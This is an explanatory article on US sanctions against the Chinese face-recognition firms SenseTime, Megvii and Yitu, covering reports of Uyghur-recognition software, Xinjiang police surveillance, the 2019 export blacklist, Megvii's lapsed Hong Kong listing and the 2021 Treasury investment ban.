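# SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu: the US sanctions over surveillance in Xinjiang

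## Three face-recognition companies and the reports of Uyghur recognition before October 2019

SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu are Chinese artificial intelligence companies that built their early business on face recognition, software that identifies people from images of their faces. Their customers included police forces across China. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put all three on its Entity List, which means suppliers need a licence to send them US-controlled goods, software and technology. In December 2021 the US Treasury barred Americans from trading in their securities. Both departments cited the surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people, and of other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in north-west China.

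Much of the dispute concerns the difference between the claim that a company's software could pick out Uyghur faces and the claim that police in Xinjiang used it to do so. By October 2019, journalists had published a good deal of evidence for the first claim and much less for the second.

### The companies and their official status

SenseTime began as a research project at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. According to the university, Tang Xiao'ou, a professor there, founded the company with his team in 2014. The computer scientist Xu Li was another founder. The university says SenseTime was worth more than $4.5 billion in 2018, after a $620 million funding round, and the Wall Street Journal reported a value of $7.7 billion by the end of that year. SenseTime's police products search video footage for faces.

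Yin Qi and two college friends started Megvii in Beijing in 2011, and the company released its main product, Face++, the following year. People in China use Face++ to unlock phones, make payments and prove their identity at banks, railway stations and airports. Megvii raised $750 million in May 2019, at a valuation of more than $4 billion. Fortune (2018) described SenseTime and Megvii as leaders in China's surveillance market and their face-recognition systems as probably the most powerful in the world.

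Yitu, the third company, is from Shanghai. Leo Zhu, a statistician with a doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles, founded it with Lin Chenxi in 2012. Public security bureaus, the Chinese police authorities at regional, city and county level, use its Dragonfly Eye software to identify people and vehicles. Yitu too had been valued at over $1 billion by 2019.

According to a report by the US broadcaster NPR, carried by the New Mexico public radio station KUNM (2018), Megvii and SenseTime had both sold technology to public security bureaus (the police) under "Sharp Eyes", a programme to join China's existing security cameras into one national network. Megvii's vice president, Xie Yinan, said in the report that government demand had helped the company innovate quickly. "In America, people are too busy discussing how they should use it," Xie said.

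The Ministry of Science and Technology also chose each of the three companies to run a "national open innovation platform" for one branch of AI. The press usually translates this status as national "AI champion". SenseTime received it for computer vision in 2018. In August 2019 the ministry added ten more companies, bringing the total to 15. Dai's *China adds Huawei, Hikvision to expanded ‘national team’ spearheading country’s AI efforts* lists Megvii among them for "image perception" and Yitu for "image computing".

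The Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction Work* (2019) sets out the terms. A champion has to share software, models and test data with smaller firms, report every year, and find most of the money itself. The ministry can close a platform that has "a negative effect on society". In exchange, the companies got official backing and, in some cases, access to public systems. DigiChina's *Drafting China’s National AI Team for Governance* (2019) reports that Tencent gained access to public medical data and SenseTime to surveillance systems. The champion title is good evidence that a company was close to the state, but not that it had a contract in Xinjiang, since Tencent and the smartphone maker Xiaomi also held it.

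### Xinjiang and its police platform

The security build-up in Xinjiang began in late 2016, soon after Chen Quanguo arrived from Tibet as the region's Communist Party secretary. Chen's administration put small police stations on street corners, set up checkpoints across the region and collected DNA samples, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65. Officials called this a campaign against separatism, terrorism and extremism. There had been violence in the region, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, the regional capital.

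The campaign also filled detention camps. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (May 2019) cites credible estimates of up to one million people in "political education" camps. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) noted that a UN panel had cited the same figure. The Chinese government denies mass detention and describes the sites as training centres that counter Islamic extremism.

The study is mainly about the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP, the police system that gathers personal data in Xinjiang and flags people for investigation. A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, supplied the platform. Human Rights Watch obtained a November 2017 version of the mobile app that officers use to access it, and had Cure53, a Berlin security firm, reverse-engineer the app.

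The platform receives data from cameras, some with face recognition or night vision, from "wifi sniffers" that pick up the unique addresses of phones and computers, and from checkpoints that record identity cards. Officers on home visits enter further details, including a person's height, blood type and car colour. The platform then looks for behaviour that departs from what its designers considered normal. Many of its rules seem to be simple conditional statements, such as one that calls for an investigation if the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner. Heavy electricity use, a phone that drops off the network, or a relative who has stayed abroad too long can also trigger an alert. Officers then receive instructions through the app to question the person and report back. When the system picks someone out at a checkpoint, the code provides for three responses: collecting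 information, holding the person for interrogation, or arresting them immediately.

Most of these rules don't mention ethnicity or religion, and Human Rights Watch concluded that the IJOP collects data on everyone in the region. The platform could therefore operate without software to predict who is Uyghur. Face recognition did supply it with data, but was used to identify individuals.

### From a face to a name, or to an ethnic label

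Face-recognition software first uses a detector to find the faces in each video frame. It rotates and scales each face so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions, and a neural network then converts the result into a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, called an embedding. Engineers train the network so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones.

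To find a name, the system compares the new embedding with stored embeddings of known people, such as everyone on a police watch list. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, treated as vectors. If the best score exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator, the system reports a match and displays that person's record. It cannot correctly match someone whose picture is not in the stored collection.

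An attribute classifier starts from the same face, and often from the same embedding, but outputs a category. It computes a probability for each of a fixed set of labels, such as male or female, an age band, or an ethnicity. Developers train it on labelled faces. It needs no stored picture of the passer-by and produces no name. Minority recognition uses a classifier of this kind to estimate whether a person belongs to an ethnic minority, in this case usually the Uyghurs. Police can combine the two tools by first tagging everyone the software classifies as Uyghur and then searching for their names.

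A classifier that labels faces as Uyghur can miss Uyghurs or wrongly tag other people, and the rarer Uyghurs are in a crowd, the larger the share of alerts that are false. In a hypothetical example, a camera films 100,000 passers-by, of whom 100 are Uyghur, and the classifier detects 95% of the Uyghurs and wrongly tags 5% of everyone else. It produces 95 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones (5% of the other 99,900 people), so fewer than 2% of its 5,090 alerts are correct.

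In general, if π is the share of Uyghurs in the crowd, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alerts is

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

Cutting false alarms to 1% in the example raises that share only to about 9%. But if half of the passers-by were Uyghur, the original classifier would be right in 95% of its alerts. The software's alerts are therefore least reliable in cities with few Uyghur residents, which is where reporters found police using it. Better accuracy would not remove the objection that even a correct alert singles a person out for police attention on the basis of ethnicity alone.

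### The New York Times investigation

On 14 April 2019 the New York Times published an investigation by Paul Mozur into police use of minority recognition. The China Project's *‘Automated racism’* (2019) reports that the newspaper spoke to five people with direct knowledge of the systems and reviewed police databases, government procurement documents and the AI companies' advertising material. Experts told the Times that the practice was the first known case of a government deliberately using AI for racial profiling.

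Several of the places are on the other side of the country from Xinjiang. Police were using the technology in the wealthy eastern cities of Hangzhou and Wenzhou and along the coast of Fujian province. In Sanmenxia, a city on the Yellow River in central China, the authorities ran a system that checked 500,000 times in one month whether residents were Uyghurs. That figure does not show how many people the cameras filmed or how many of them the software tagged. At the 5% false-alarm rate of the invented example, checks on that scale would produce about 25,000 wrong tags a month.

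Almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought the same technology since 2018. One tender, from the central province of Shaanxi, was for a camera system able to sort faces by "Uyghur/non-Uyghur attributes". The Sanmenxia records are stronger evidence than a tender, which proves only that a buyer wanted a function, because they come from a system in operation. The software in Sanmenxia also kept its results, and according to Hong Kong Free Press, police could later search the records of people it had marked as Uyghur. The Ministry of Public Security did not answer the newspaper's faxed request for comment.

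The investigation named five companies as having worked on the technology: Yitu, Megvii, SenseTime, CloudWalk (another face-recognition firm) and the camera maker Hikvision. The China Project's summary does not match any of them to a particular city, so it does not show whose software ran in Sanmenxia. For the three companies here, the findings are evidence of a capability and of a market in which Chinese police were buying it, but they do not show who supplied whom. The deployments they describe were outside Xinjiang. Product documents and patents relating to individual companies came to light only from 2020 onwards.

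The coverage names Yitu as one of the five developers but does not link it to any project in Xinjiang. The public cases against SenseTime and Megvii each also included a connection to Xinjiang itself.

### SenseTime's policing venture with Leon

In November 2017 SenseTime set up a "smart policing" company, Tangli Technology, with Leon Technology, a Xinjiang firm that supplied surveillance and data analysis. SenseTime held 51% of the venture. In April 2019, in the same week as the New York Times investigation, the Financial Times reported that SenseTime had sold that stake to Leon. The China Project quotes the Financial Times as saying that no major Chinese technology company had pulled out of operations in the region before. Fortune (2021) reported that SenseTime had sold 51% of Leon itself, which appears to be a mistake, since the earlier report names the joint venture.

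Leon Technology (2018), the partner company, told investors in an April 2018 filing that the regional authorities had made "social stability" Xinjiang's first task for 2017 and that the company had adjusted its business to suit. It had quickly opened a subsidiary in Kashgar, in southern Xinjiang, to do what the filing calls stability-maintenance work. It had also taken on public surveillance projects in Kashgar and Aksu and border monitoring in at least five other areas. Its revenue for the year rose 168% to 973 million yuan.

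Leon's list includes an "integrated operations platform" for Kashgar. The platform's Chinese name is close to the IJOP's but lacks the word for "joint", and the procurement notices that Human Rights Watch found list the CETC subsidiary as the IJOP's supplier. Leon may have built a local counterpart to the IJOP, a part of it, or a separate system with a similar name. Leon's description of these contracts does not mention SenseTime, and the two companies did not form Tangli until late in the year.

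As majority owner of the venture, a local company, SenseTime was in the Xinjiang policing business for about 17 months during the years of mass detention. This is a more direct link to the region than anything in the New York Times findings, but it does not show that SenseTime's software ran on a police camera in Xinjiang or that Tangli sold minority recognition. The sale did not necessarily remove any technology from Tangli. Leon told investors that Tangli would carry on with its strategy and that its research team had mastered the key technologies, which suggests that the expertise did not leave with SenseTime.

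SenseTime's reply to the US blacklisting that October, as quoted by Fortune, did not address any of this. The company said it was "deeply disappointed" and was "actively developing" a code of ethics for AI. Such codes were becoming more common in China at the time. GISWatch's *Algorithmic oppression with Chinese characteristics* (2019), a survey from the law faculty of the university where SenseTime began, compared the new talk of AI ethics in China with the use of face recognition on Uyghurs and found that the two did not match.

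### Megvii and the code in the police app

The Xinjiang claim against Megvii was more specific, but it did not hold up. In its study of the IJOP app, published on 2 May 2019, Human Rights Watch stated that the app used a Face++ function to check whether a person's face matched the photograph on an identity card, or whether the pictures on two documents matched. If this had been true, officers would have been using Megvii's product as they questioned residents. Megvii had told the organisation the day before publication that it had no relationship with the IJOP, and the study included that denial.

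On 27 May Megvii added that it had checked its access logs and that the Face++ account in the app's code had never been in active use. A company's own logs are weak evidence by themselves, but Human Rights Watch then re-examined the code and independently confirmed that the Face++ code, which was in the app's log-in function, did not work. Even if it had worked, it would presumably have checked the face of the officer opening the app. The app does have a function for comparing faces with identity cards, but the corrected text no longer attributes it to Megvii.

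Human Rights Watch issued the correction in early June. Dai, in *AI unicorn Megvii not behind app used for surveillance in Xinjiang*, quoted its statement that Megvii "seems not to have collaborated" in the app. Human Rights Watch removed Megvii's name from its recommendations but added that they applied to any company supplying public security technology in Xinjiang.

The correction clears Megvii of the claim about the app, but only for the one version that the researchers had. They had no access to the central IJOP system, which they called "largely a black box", and could not establish whose software ran on the cameras that fed it. Their work therefore does not show whether Megvii was involved there. The correction also does not affect the New York Times finding that Megvii had worked on minority recognition, which rested on other evidence.

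When the report was corrected, Megvii was one of five Chinese companies that the Trump administration was said to be considering barring from American technology, according to BloombergQuint's *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police*. Megvii said it was "not aware of being on any U.S. government list." Four months later, the US blacklisted it in a round that covered eight companies and 20 public security bureaus, according to the Oman Observer's *US widens blacklist to include China’s top AI startups* (2019).

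## The October 2019 export blacklist and Megvii's Hong Kong listing

The Commerce Department announced the blacklisting on 7 October 2019, and it took effect two days later. The department said it was unrelated to the high-level US-China trade talks due within days, as Elegant (2019) reported in *3 of China's Leading A.I. Firms Land on U.S.'s Latest Blacklist*. The rule added 28 names to the Entity List. Twenty were police bodies: the public security bureau of the Xinjiang region, 18 local bureaus under it, and the Xinjiang Police College. The other eight were companies: SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and two smaller firms, Xiamen Meiya Pico and Yixin.

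### How the Entity List works

A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. The legal standard appears in *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the rule issued by Commerce's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so now, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard requires much less than proof, and it allows the committee to list a company for what it might do. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one or change its entry, so a single department can keep a company on the list. Federal law also exempts these rules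 from public notice and comment, so Commerce did not have to hear from the companies before listing them.

Once a company is on the list, suppliers need a licence to send it anything "subject to" the US export regulations, whether it is the buyer, an intermediary, the final recipient or the end user. The regulations cover goods in or from the United States, and goods made elsewhere with enough controlled American parts or technology, so a supplier in Taiwan or Europe may need a licence too. Hogan Lovells' *BIS targets alleged human rights violations by expanding Entity List* (2019), a law firm's note to clients, advised non-US companies and universities to look carefully at their dealings with the 28 listed entities.

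Commerce reviews most applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning it will normally refuse them. It judges a short list of items case by case, mostly equipment for detecting explosives and chemical or biological hazards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's July 2020 *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* extended case-by-case review to items needed to detect, identify and treat infectious disease, but neither exception helped a face-recognition company buy chips or servers.

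The rule did not stop a blacklisted company from selling its own products, freeze its assets, or bar Americans from investing in it, so Megvii's American banks could lawfully go on preparing its share sale. Some press reports described the rule too broadly. Caixin Global's *Chinese Companies Protest Inclusion in U.S. Export Blacklist* (2019), for example, said US companies would need approval "to do any kind of business" with the 28.

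### One finding for 28 names

The committee published a single finding for all 28 entities on the list. It determined that the police bodies were "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy interests and that the eight companies were "enabling" those activities. It described all of them as implicated in human rights abuses in China's campaign of "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

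The notice contains no facts about any single company, such as a contract, a product or a customer. It does not show whether the committee relied on the New York Times investigation, intelligence or something else, or how the committee judged Human Rights Watch's correction about Megvii. Two years later, a Commerce spokesperson told Axios only that SenseTime's listing resulted from "information available to the Department of Commerce" and the committee (*Scoop*, 2021).

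The notice gives no details specific to each company except its name and addresses. It lists at least one address in Xinjiang for each of Hikvision, Dahua, Meiya Pico and Yixin. Megvii and SenseTime have only Beijing addresses, and Yitu's is an office tower in Shanghai. An address identifies a company and is not evidence of wrongdoing, but the notice does not document even an office in Xinjiang for these three. The committee may well have had the specific facts its standard requires, but it did not publish them. The listing therefore records what the US government alleged and does not independently confirm the earlier journalism.

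Analysts told The Wire China in 2020 that the blacklisting was an unprecedented use of a list meant to protect national security, not human rights. But the regulations allow listings on foreign policy grounds alone, and the committee relied on those grounds.

### The companies' replies and MIT's review

All three companies protested. SenseTime urged the US government to re-examine the decision, Megvii complained that Washington had targeted it "without any evidence", and Yitu said it would stay in touch with US officials. China's foreign ministry called the human rights allegations "nonsense".

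According to NBC Washington, SenseTime also said that it had no business in Xinjiang and did not know of its technology being used there. The claim to have no business there could have been true in October 2019, but only because SenseTime had sold its stake in the policing venture with Leon that April. In its 2020 statement to The Wire China, SenseTime went further, saying its technology "has never been applied for any unethical practices". Any company would find it hard to know that about software its customers already have.

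Megvii said in an emailed statement quoted by Elegant that projects in Xinjiang had brought in about 1% of its revenue in 2018 and nothing in the first half of 2019. It cited these figures to support its view that there were "no grounds" for the listing, but in doing so it conceded that it had worked in the region during the years of mass detention. It did not identify the projects or the customers. Revenue is also a poor guide to how much a product matters to the police, since cheap software can run on many cameras. An industry expert had told Caixin Global (2019) that Megvii usually sold to system integrators, firms that combine equipment from several suppliers for a final customer such as a government agency. It is unclear whether the 1% includes sales that reached Xinjiang in this way.

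The Associated Press (2019) reported that, after the listing, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was reviewing its partnerships with SenseTime and iFlytek. The MIT-SenseTime Alliance on Artificial Intelligence was funding several research projects at the university. MIT promised to review its ties with all the newly listed organisations and to "modify any interactions, as necessary", according to Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Project Is Under Review at MIT After U.S. Blacklists Company* (2019).

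The rule did not require MIT to end the alliance, and MIT did not promise to. Accepting a blacklisted company's money is not an export, and US export rules exempt fundamental research that a university intends to publish. MIT would have needed a licence to give SenseTime controlled equipment or unpublished software, but it was otherwise free to decide whether to keep the company as a partner.

### How far the SenseTime entry reached

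The committee first listed the company as "Sense Time", at an office in Beijing's Tsinghua Science Park. SenseTime is a group of legally separate companies, and the entry did not specify which one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's June 2020 *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* put the entry under the name of a subsidiary, Beijing SenseTime Technology Development, and kept "Sense Time" as an alias at the same address. The bureau described this as adding a name. It made the same kind of change to Hikvision's entry, which suggests that it was tidying up the list rather than exempting the rest of SenseTime.

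In August 2021 SenseTime filed a prospectus for its own Hong Kong share sale, citing an opinion from the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed that the restrictions covered only Beijing SenseTime. It told investors that the blacklisting "has not had any material adverse impact" on the parent company's business. Axios reported this on 29 September 2021, after the surveillance trade publication IPVM found the passage in the 672-page document. Axios explained that Entity List restrictions apply to the companies named, not to their parents or sister firms.

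Beijing SenseTime owned 68 of the 100 patents that SenseTime considered material to its business. In July 2021 the copyright notice on the group's main website still named Beijing SenseTime, but by 20 August, the day of the filing, it named Shanghai SenseTime, a sister company. According to Chinascope's summary of IPVM's report, the group's ownership chart showed Beijing SenseTime as an isolated subsidiary, although more SenseTime employees on LinkedIn were in Beijing than anywhere else.

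None of this shows that SenseTime broke the rules. Changing a web page has no effect on export law, which depends on who receives and uses the goods. On the lawyers' reading, an American supplier could sell servers to Shanghai SenseTime without an Entity List licence. The supplier would still need one if Beijing SenseTime were the end user, and Shanghai SenseTime would need one to pass the servers on to Beijing SenseTime.

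It was unclear whether Commerce had intended such a narrow reading, as Bloomberg News noted in *Blacklisted China AI Firm Says Just One Unit Subject to Sanction*, since the 2020 wording seemed to cover more of the group. The department's reply to Axios referred to "Beijing SenseTime's placement on the Entity List", which is consistent with the lawyers' view but does not endorse it. Their reading is defensible because the main entry names one company. But most people know the whole group by the alias, so a cautious supplier had reason to apply for a licence anyway. SenseTime told investors that it had put export controls in place for the entire group.

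On 30 September 2025, Commerce tried to close gaps of this kind by publishing a rule that extended the restrictions to any company in which listed parties own at least 50%. It suspended the rule for a year that November. Shortly before the suspension was due to end, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the extension as part of the US-China trade truce. The 50% rule therefore does not apply in December 2026, and suppliers do not need to include a subsidiary in their licence checks merely because a listed company owns it.

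Even when in force, the rule might not cover Shanghai SenseTime. It extends from a listed company down to the companies it owns, and Beijing SenseTime is itself a subsidiary. The rule would cover Shanghai SenseTime, its sister company, only if Beijing SenseTime or other listed parties held at least half of it.

### Megvii's application

On 25 August 2019, six weeks before the blacklisting, Megvii filed a draft prospectus and became the first mainland AI company to confirm plans to list in Hong Kong, according to Zhao (2019). The draft did not give the offering's size or date. *Chinese A.I. Startup Megvii Files for an IPO in Hong Kong* (Elegant, 2019) put the expected proceeds at between $500 million and $1 billion and the likely date in the fourth quarter. The joint sponsors, the banks that check a company's disclosures and vouch for its application, were Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and JPMorgan.

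Megvii's revenue tripled in the first half of 2019, to 949 million yuan (about $133 million). The Star (2019) reported that 73% of it came from "city IoT solutions", products that help government agencies and other clients with public safety and traffic. Most of the business Megvii was offering investors was therefore the kind that the US government was about to penalise.

Zhao reported that Megvii had reconsidered the listing earlier in the year because of foreign investors' doubts about China's use of face recognition and the trade dispute with the US. Hong Kong was also in its third month of mass protests, and Alibaba, whose affiliates were Megvii's largest shareholder, had just postponed its own listing there.

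The draft included about 40 pages of risk factors. Megvii told investors that it could not rule out serious harm to its business if the US imposed trade restrictions on it, according to the South China Morning Post's *China AI start-up Megvii pushes ahead with IPO despite US blacklisting*. TechNode quotes a warning that losing access to "certain goods and technologies" might impair Megvii's ability to develop products. Megvii also complained that the Human Rights Watch report, though since corrected, had done "significant damages to our reputation".

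### From the blacklisting to the lapse

The day after the announcement, Goldman Sachs said it was "evaluating" its role in Megvii's listing "in light of the recent developments", according to the Oman Observer's *Goldman evaluating role in China's Megvii IPO after US blacklist* (2019). Citigroup and JPMorgan declined to comment. Megvii still aimed for a hearing before the exchange's listing committee in early November. It also appealed to Washington against the blacklisting, which had cut off its supply of Nvidia chips. Its chief executive, Yin Qi, told staff that a long tech war had begun and that rebuilding the supply chain was "unavoidable".

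In early November Bloomberg reported that Megvii was discussing with its advisers whether to delay its listing until it was off the Entity List. One person familiar with the talks doubted that Megvii could reach a valuation of even $3.5 billion, below the $4 billion of its last funding round, according to the South China Morning Post's *China AI start-up Megvii considers delaying IPO on US trade blacklist concerns*. Megvii denied any delay the next day (South China Morning Post, *Chinese face recognition firm Megvii denies report it is mulling delay*). By 20 November it was seeking approval for a $500 million share sale, TechNode (2019) reported, which was half the highest earlier estimate but within the range expected in August.

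Opponents of the listing were meanwhile urging the public to complain to the exchange. Their campaign letter argued that Megvii had broken the listing rules by failing to disclose the risk of sanctions adequately. On 22 November Bloomberg reported, in an article reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Hong Kong* (2019), that the exchange had sent Megvii further questions, some of them about these complaints. The letter was only partly right, since the August draft did mention US trade restrictions, but the draft described them as a possibility and by November they had been imposed. Megvii put off the listing until 2020 after receiving the questions, according to Udemans, a reporter at TechNode.

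The Hong Kong exchange probably approved Megvii's listing in January 2020, although some histories of the application go straight from the November questions to its expiry. The National's *Chinese AI firm Megvii cleared for $500m Hong Kong IPO* reported the approval that month, as did GlobalCapital's *US blacklisted-Megvii wins approval for Hong Kong IPO*, which cited two people close to the deal. The two outlets may have had the same sources, and the exchange and Megvii declined to comment. But nobody appears to have denied the reports, and the November questions do not contradict them. Megvii still had to update its documents and find buyers at an acceptable price before it could list. All three American banks were still working on the deal.

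A listing application in Hong Kong expires after six months. On 25 February 2020, the exchange's website showed Megvii's as "lapsed", according to TechNode (2020). Megvii told KrASIA that it would revive the application by submitting more documents, which the rules allowed for another three months (*Megvii says Hong Kong listing is still on track*). It did not, and by July that deadline had passed without a new application, Yicai Global reported.

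### Blacklist, valuation or pandemic

Megvii put off its 2019 listing after questions about US sanctions and before the first reports of the coronavirus, which suggests that the blacklist contributed more to the delay than the virus did. Investment U's *Megvii IPO*, an article in an investor newsletter, put more of the blame on the virus. After the postponement, Megvii needed full-year accounts to list in 2020, because the accounts in the draft ran only to the end of June 2019 and Hong Kong generally requires figures no more than six months old. It was waiting for those accounts when the epidemic closed businesses across China. The pandemic probably explains why Megvii missed the February deadline, but without the blacklist it might already have listed by then.

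The pandemic is a weaker explanation for Megvii's failure to reapply by July. Yin told Yicai Global that month that the company had enough cash and had restored its supply chain by changing chip suppliers. He attributed the trouble with the listing to changes in the "international environment" and said Megvii was in no hurry, since it wanted a market where its share price would be stable. Its accounts support his claim about cash, showing about 4.7 billion yuan in cash and term deposits at the end of June 2019. Its operations had used 674 million yuan in the previous six months, so it had enough for about three and a half years at that rate and did not have to accept a low price.

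The blacklist's effect on that price is harder to isolate. Investors had worried about surveillance and the trade dispute before October, and Megvii had lost 3.4 billion yuan in 2018, partly because of an accounting change in the value of its preferred shares. But Megvii and its banks knew all this when they went ahead in August. The reported doubts about a $3.5 billion valuation came after the blacklisting, and Bloomberg's sources linked them to it. The blacklist did not prohibit the sale, but it probably prevented a 2019 listing by making investors and the exchange more cautious, and the pandemic probably then ended the application. In September 2020 Megvii began preparing to list in Shanghai instead.

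## The December 2021 investment ban and SenseTime's delayed listing

In October 2019 the main public evidence that the three companies had built minority recognition was the New York Times investigation. Over the next 15 months the trade publication IPVM found company documents that mentioned Uyghurs by name. The Atlantic's *The Tech Site That Took On China's Surveillance State* (2023) describes IPVM as a niche outlet for the surveillance industry that had begun breaking stories together with national newspapers.

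### A "Uyghur alert" in a test report

IPVM published the most important of these documents on 8 December 2020, after working on it with the Washington Post. It was a Huawei report marked confidential, but anyone could find it through Google on Huawei's European website. According to IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), the report dates from January 2018 and describes a test of whether Megvii's face-recognition software worked on Huawei's equipment. Huawei supplied the cameras, servers, storage and cloud platform, and the system ran on Nvidia chips.

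The report lists dozens of "basic functions" of Megvii's software that Huawei had verified, including "Uyghur alert", which Megvii "passed". In a separate entry, the software passed at determining ethnicity as part of "face attribute analysis". The Washington Post's *Huawei tested AI software that could recognize Uighur minorities and alert police* (2020) adds that the system could scan faces in a crowd and estimate each person's age, sex and ethnicity.

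This is better evidence against Megvii than anything public in 2019, because it came from a business partner's own files and concerns a working product. It strongly suggests that Megvii had minority recognition by early 2018. But IPVM's account gives no accuracy figures, so "passed" may mean only that an alert appeared when it should have, not that the software was reliable on a real street. The report also doesn't name a police customer or a place where the system was used.

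Huawei told IPVM that this was "simply a test" and that the system had "not seen real-world application". IPVM asked how Huawei could be certain, and did not report an answer. Huawei deleted the document. Megvii replied that its products "are not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups", but would not discuss the document on the record. China's foreign ministry called the story "purely slander" and said that the country's use of face recognition did not target any ethnic group. None of them explained why the system had a Uyghur alert among its basic functions.

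Megvii's 2019 prospectus named Emmanuel Lagarrigue, the innovation chief of the French company Schneider Electric, as a member of Megvii's AI ethics committee, but he was never a member. Lagarrigue told IPVM that Megvii had invited him in mid-2019 and that he had declined later that year. Megvii may have expected him to accept when it filed the prospectus in August.

### Patent filings that name Uyghurs

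In January 2021 IPVM published a set of Chinese patent filings. One from SenseTime, dated July 2019, discusses how face recognition could make "security protection" more efficient. Its example searches include one for "a middle-aged Uighur with sunglasses and a beard", quoted in BBC News' *Huawei patent mentions use of Uighur-spotting tech*, and one for a Uyghur person wearing a mask. Such searches work only if an attribute classifier has already labelled the faces by ethnicity.

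Megvii's June 2019 filing describes a way to correct wrongly labelled faces in a database. The possible labels include "Han, Uighur, non-Han, non-Uighur and unknown" (the Han are China's majority ethnic group). More accurate labels could help developers build software that recognises ethnic minorities, although the method would work equally well for age or sex.

A patent filing is weaker evidence than a test report, because a company can apply to patent a method it has never built or sold, and applicants often list many possible uses to make their claims broad. Baidu, the Chinese search company, gave roughly this explanation for one of its own filings, which mentioned ethnicity but not Uyghurs. The SenseTime filing shows that people at the company had thought of searching for Uyghurs as a use for its technology, but not that any police force ran such a search.

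SenseTime called the references "regrettable" and told the BBC that the filing predated its code of ethics, which it had begun to develop in mid-2019. The filing also dates from mid-2019, and a later code has no bearing on what the software could do. Megvii said it would withdraw its application because the language was "open to misunderstanding". According to Biometric Update's *Huawei, Megvii, SenseTime patents describing biometric ethnicity detection, tracking revealed*, IPVM had found a second Megvii filing that referred to detecting Uyghurs. Megvii said that filing predated its ethics code.

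Megvii also told the BBC that it "has not developed and will not develop or sell racial- or ethnic-labelling solutions". That statement is hard to reconcile with Huawei's report that Megvii's software had passed a test on ethnicity. Megvii conceded that it had "lacked appropriate control" of its marketing, sales and operations materials. This could explain an exaggerated brochure, but not a test result recorded by another company.

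Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told the BBC that the technical requirements for video surveillance set by China's Ministry of Public Security included detecting ethnicity, particularly that of Uyghurs. IPVM had found 12 recent government projects across China that required this capability. China's embassy in Washington denied that public cameras in Xinjiang "target any specific ethnicity", Asher-Schapiro reported in *Chinese tech patents tools that can detect, track Uighurs*. The test report and the patents strengthened the case that SenseTime and Megvii had worked on minority recognition, but they included nothing from Yitu and did not show that any of the companies' software was used on cameras in Xinjiang.

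### What the investment ban forbids

The Treasury's ban is based on two presidential orders. In November 2020 President Trump issued Executive Order 13959, which barred Americans from dealing in the publicly traded securities of "Communist Chinese military companies". On 3 June 2021 President Biden replaced its main sections with Executive Order 14032, which allows the Treasury to list companies that operate, or have operated, in China's defence sector or its "surveillance technology sector", as well as companies that own or control them. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps this list, called the Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List, or NS-CMIC list. Despite the name, a company can be on it without having any connection with the military.

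The surveillance test is broad. OFAC says in its guidance that it expects to focus on companies involved in surveillance outside China, or in developing, marketing, selling or exporting technology that "is, was, or can be used" to watch religious or ethnic minorities. Because of the words "can be used", the Treasury does not have to show that any police force used a product this way. Evidence of what the software could do, such as a test report or a patent, may be enough.

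Sixty days after a company is added to the list, Americans may no longer buy or sell its publicly traded securities, or funds and derivatives designed to give exposure to them. The ban covers US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, US companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. Existing holders may still sell until 365 days after the company was added. They can also keep their holdings and collect dividends, according to FindKnowDo's *OFAC Issues New FAQs on Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Sanctions*. After the deadline, they need a licence to sell. According to the guidance reproduced by BankersOnline, a US bank that receives a forbidden order after the deadline must reject it and report it within ten business days.

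The investment ban is much milder than the Treasury's usual sanction, which blocks a target's assets. People and companies blocked in this way are called "specially designated nationals", or SDNs. Americans must freeze any SDN property they hold and can have almost no dealings with SDNs. Blocking also extends automatically to any company in which blocked parties own at least half. The investment ban has no such ownership rule. Americans can still buy products from a company under the ban or sell it goods and services, subject to other laws such as the export blacklist. They can also advise foreign investors who want to buy its shares.

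On 10 December 2021, Human Rights Day, the Treasury blocked the assets of Shohrat Zakir and Erken Tuniyaz, the former and acting heads of Xinjiang's government, and put SenseTime on the NS-CMIC list. On 16 December it added eight more companies, including Megvii and Yitu. The December additions were the Biden administration's first since June, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2021). Megvii and Yitu had no publicly traded shares at the time, so the ban affected them mainly as an obstacle to a future listing.

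### The Treasury's grounds

Unlike the Commerce Department in 2019, the US Treasury published separate grounds for each company. Its case against SenseTime, set out in *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse*, concerns a subsidiary, Shenzhen SenseTime Technology. The Treasury alleged that the subsidiary had developed face-recognition programs that could determine ethnicity, "with a particular focus on identifying ethnic Uyghurs", and that its patent applications had highlighted an ability to identify Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses and masks.

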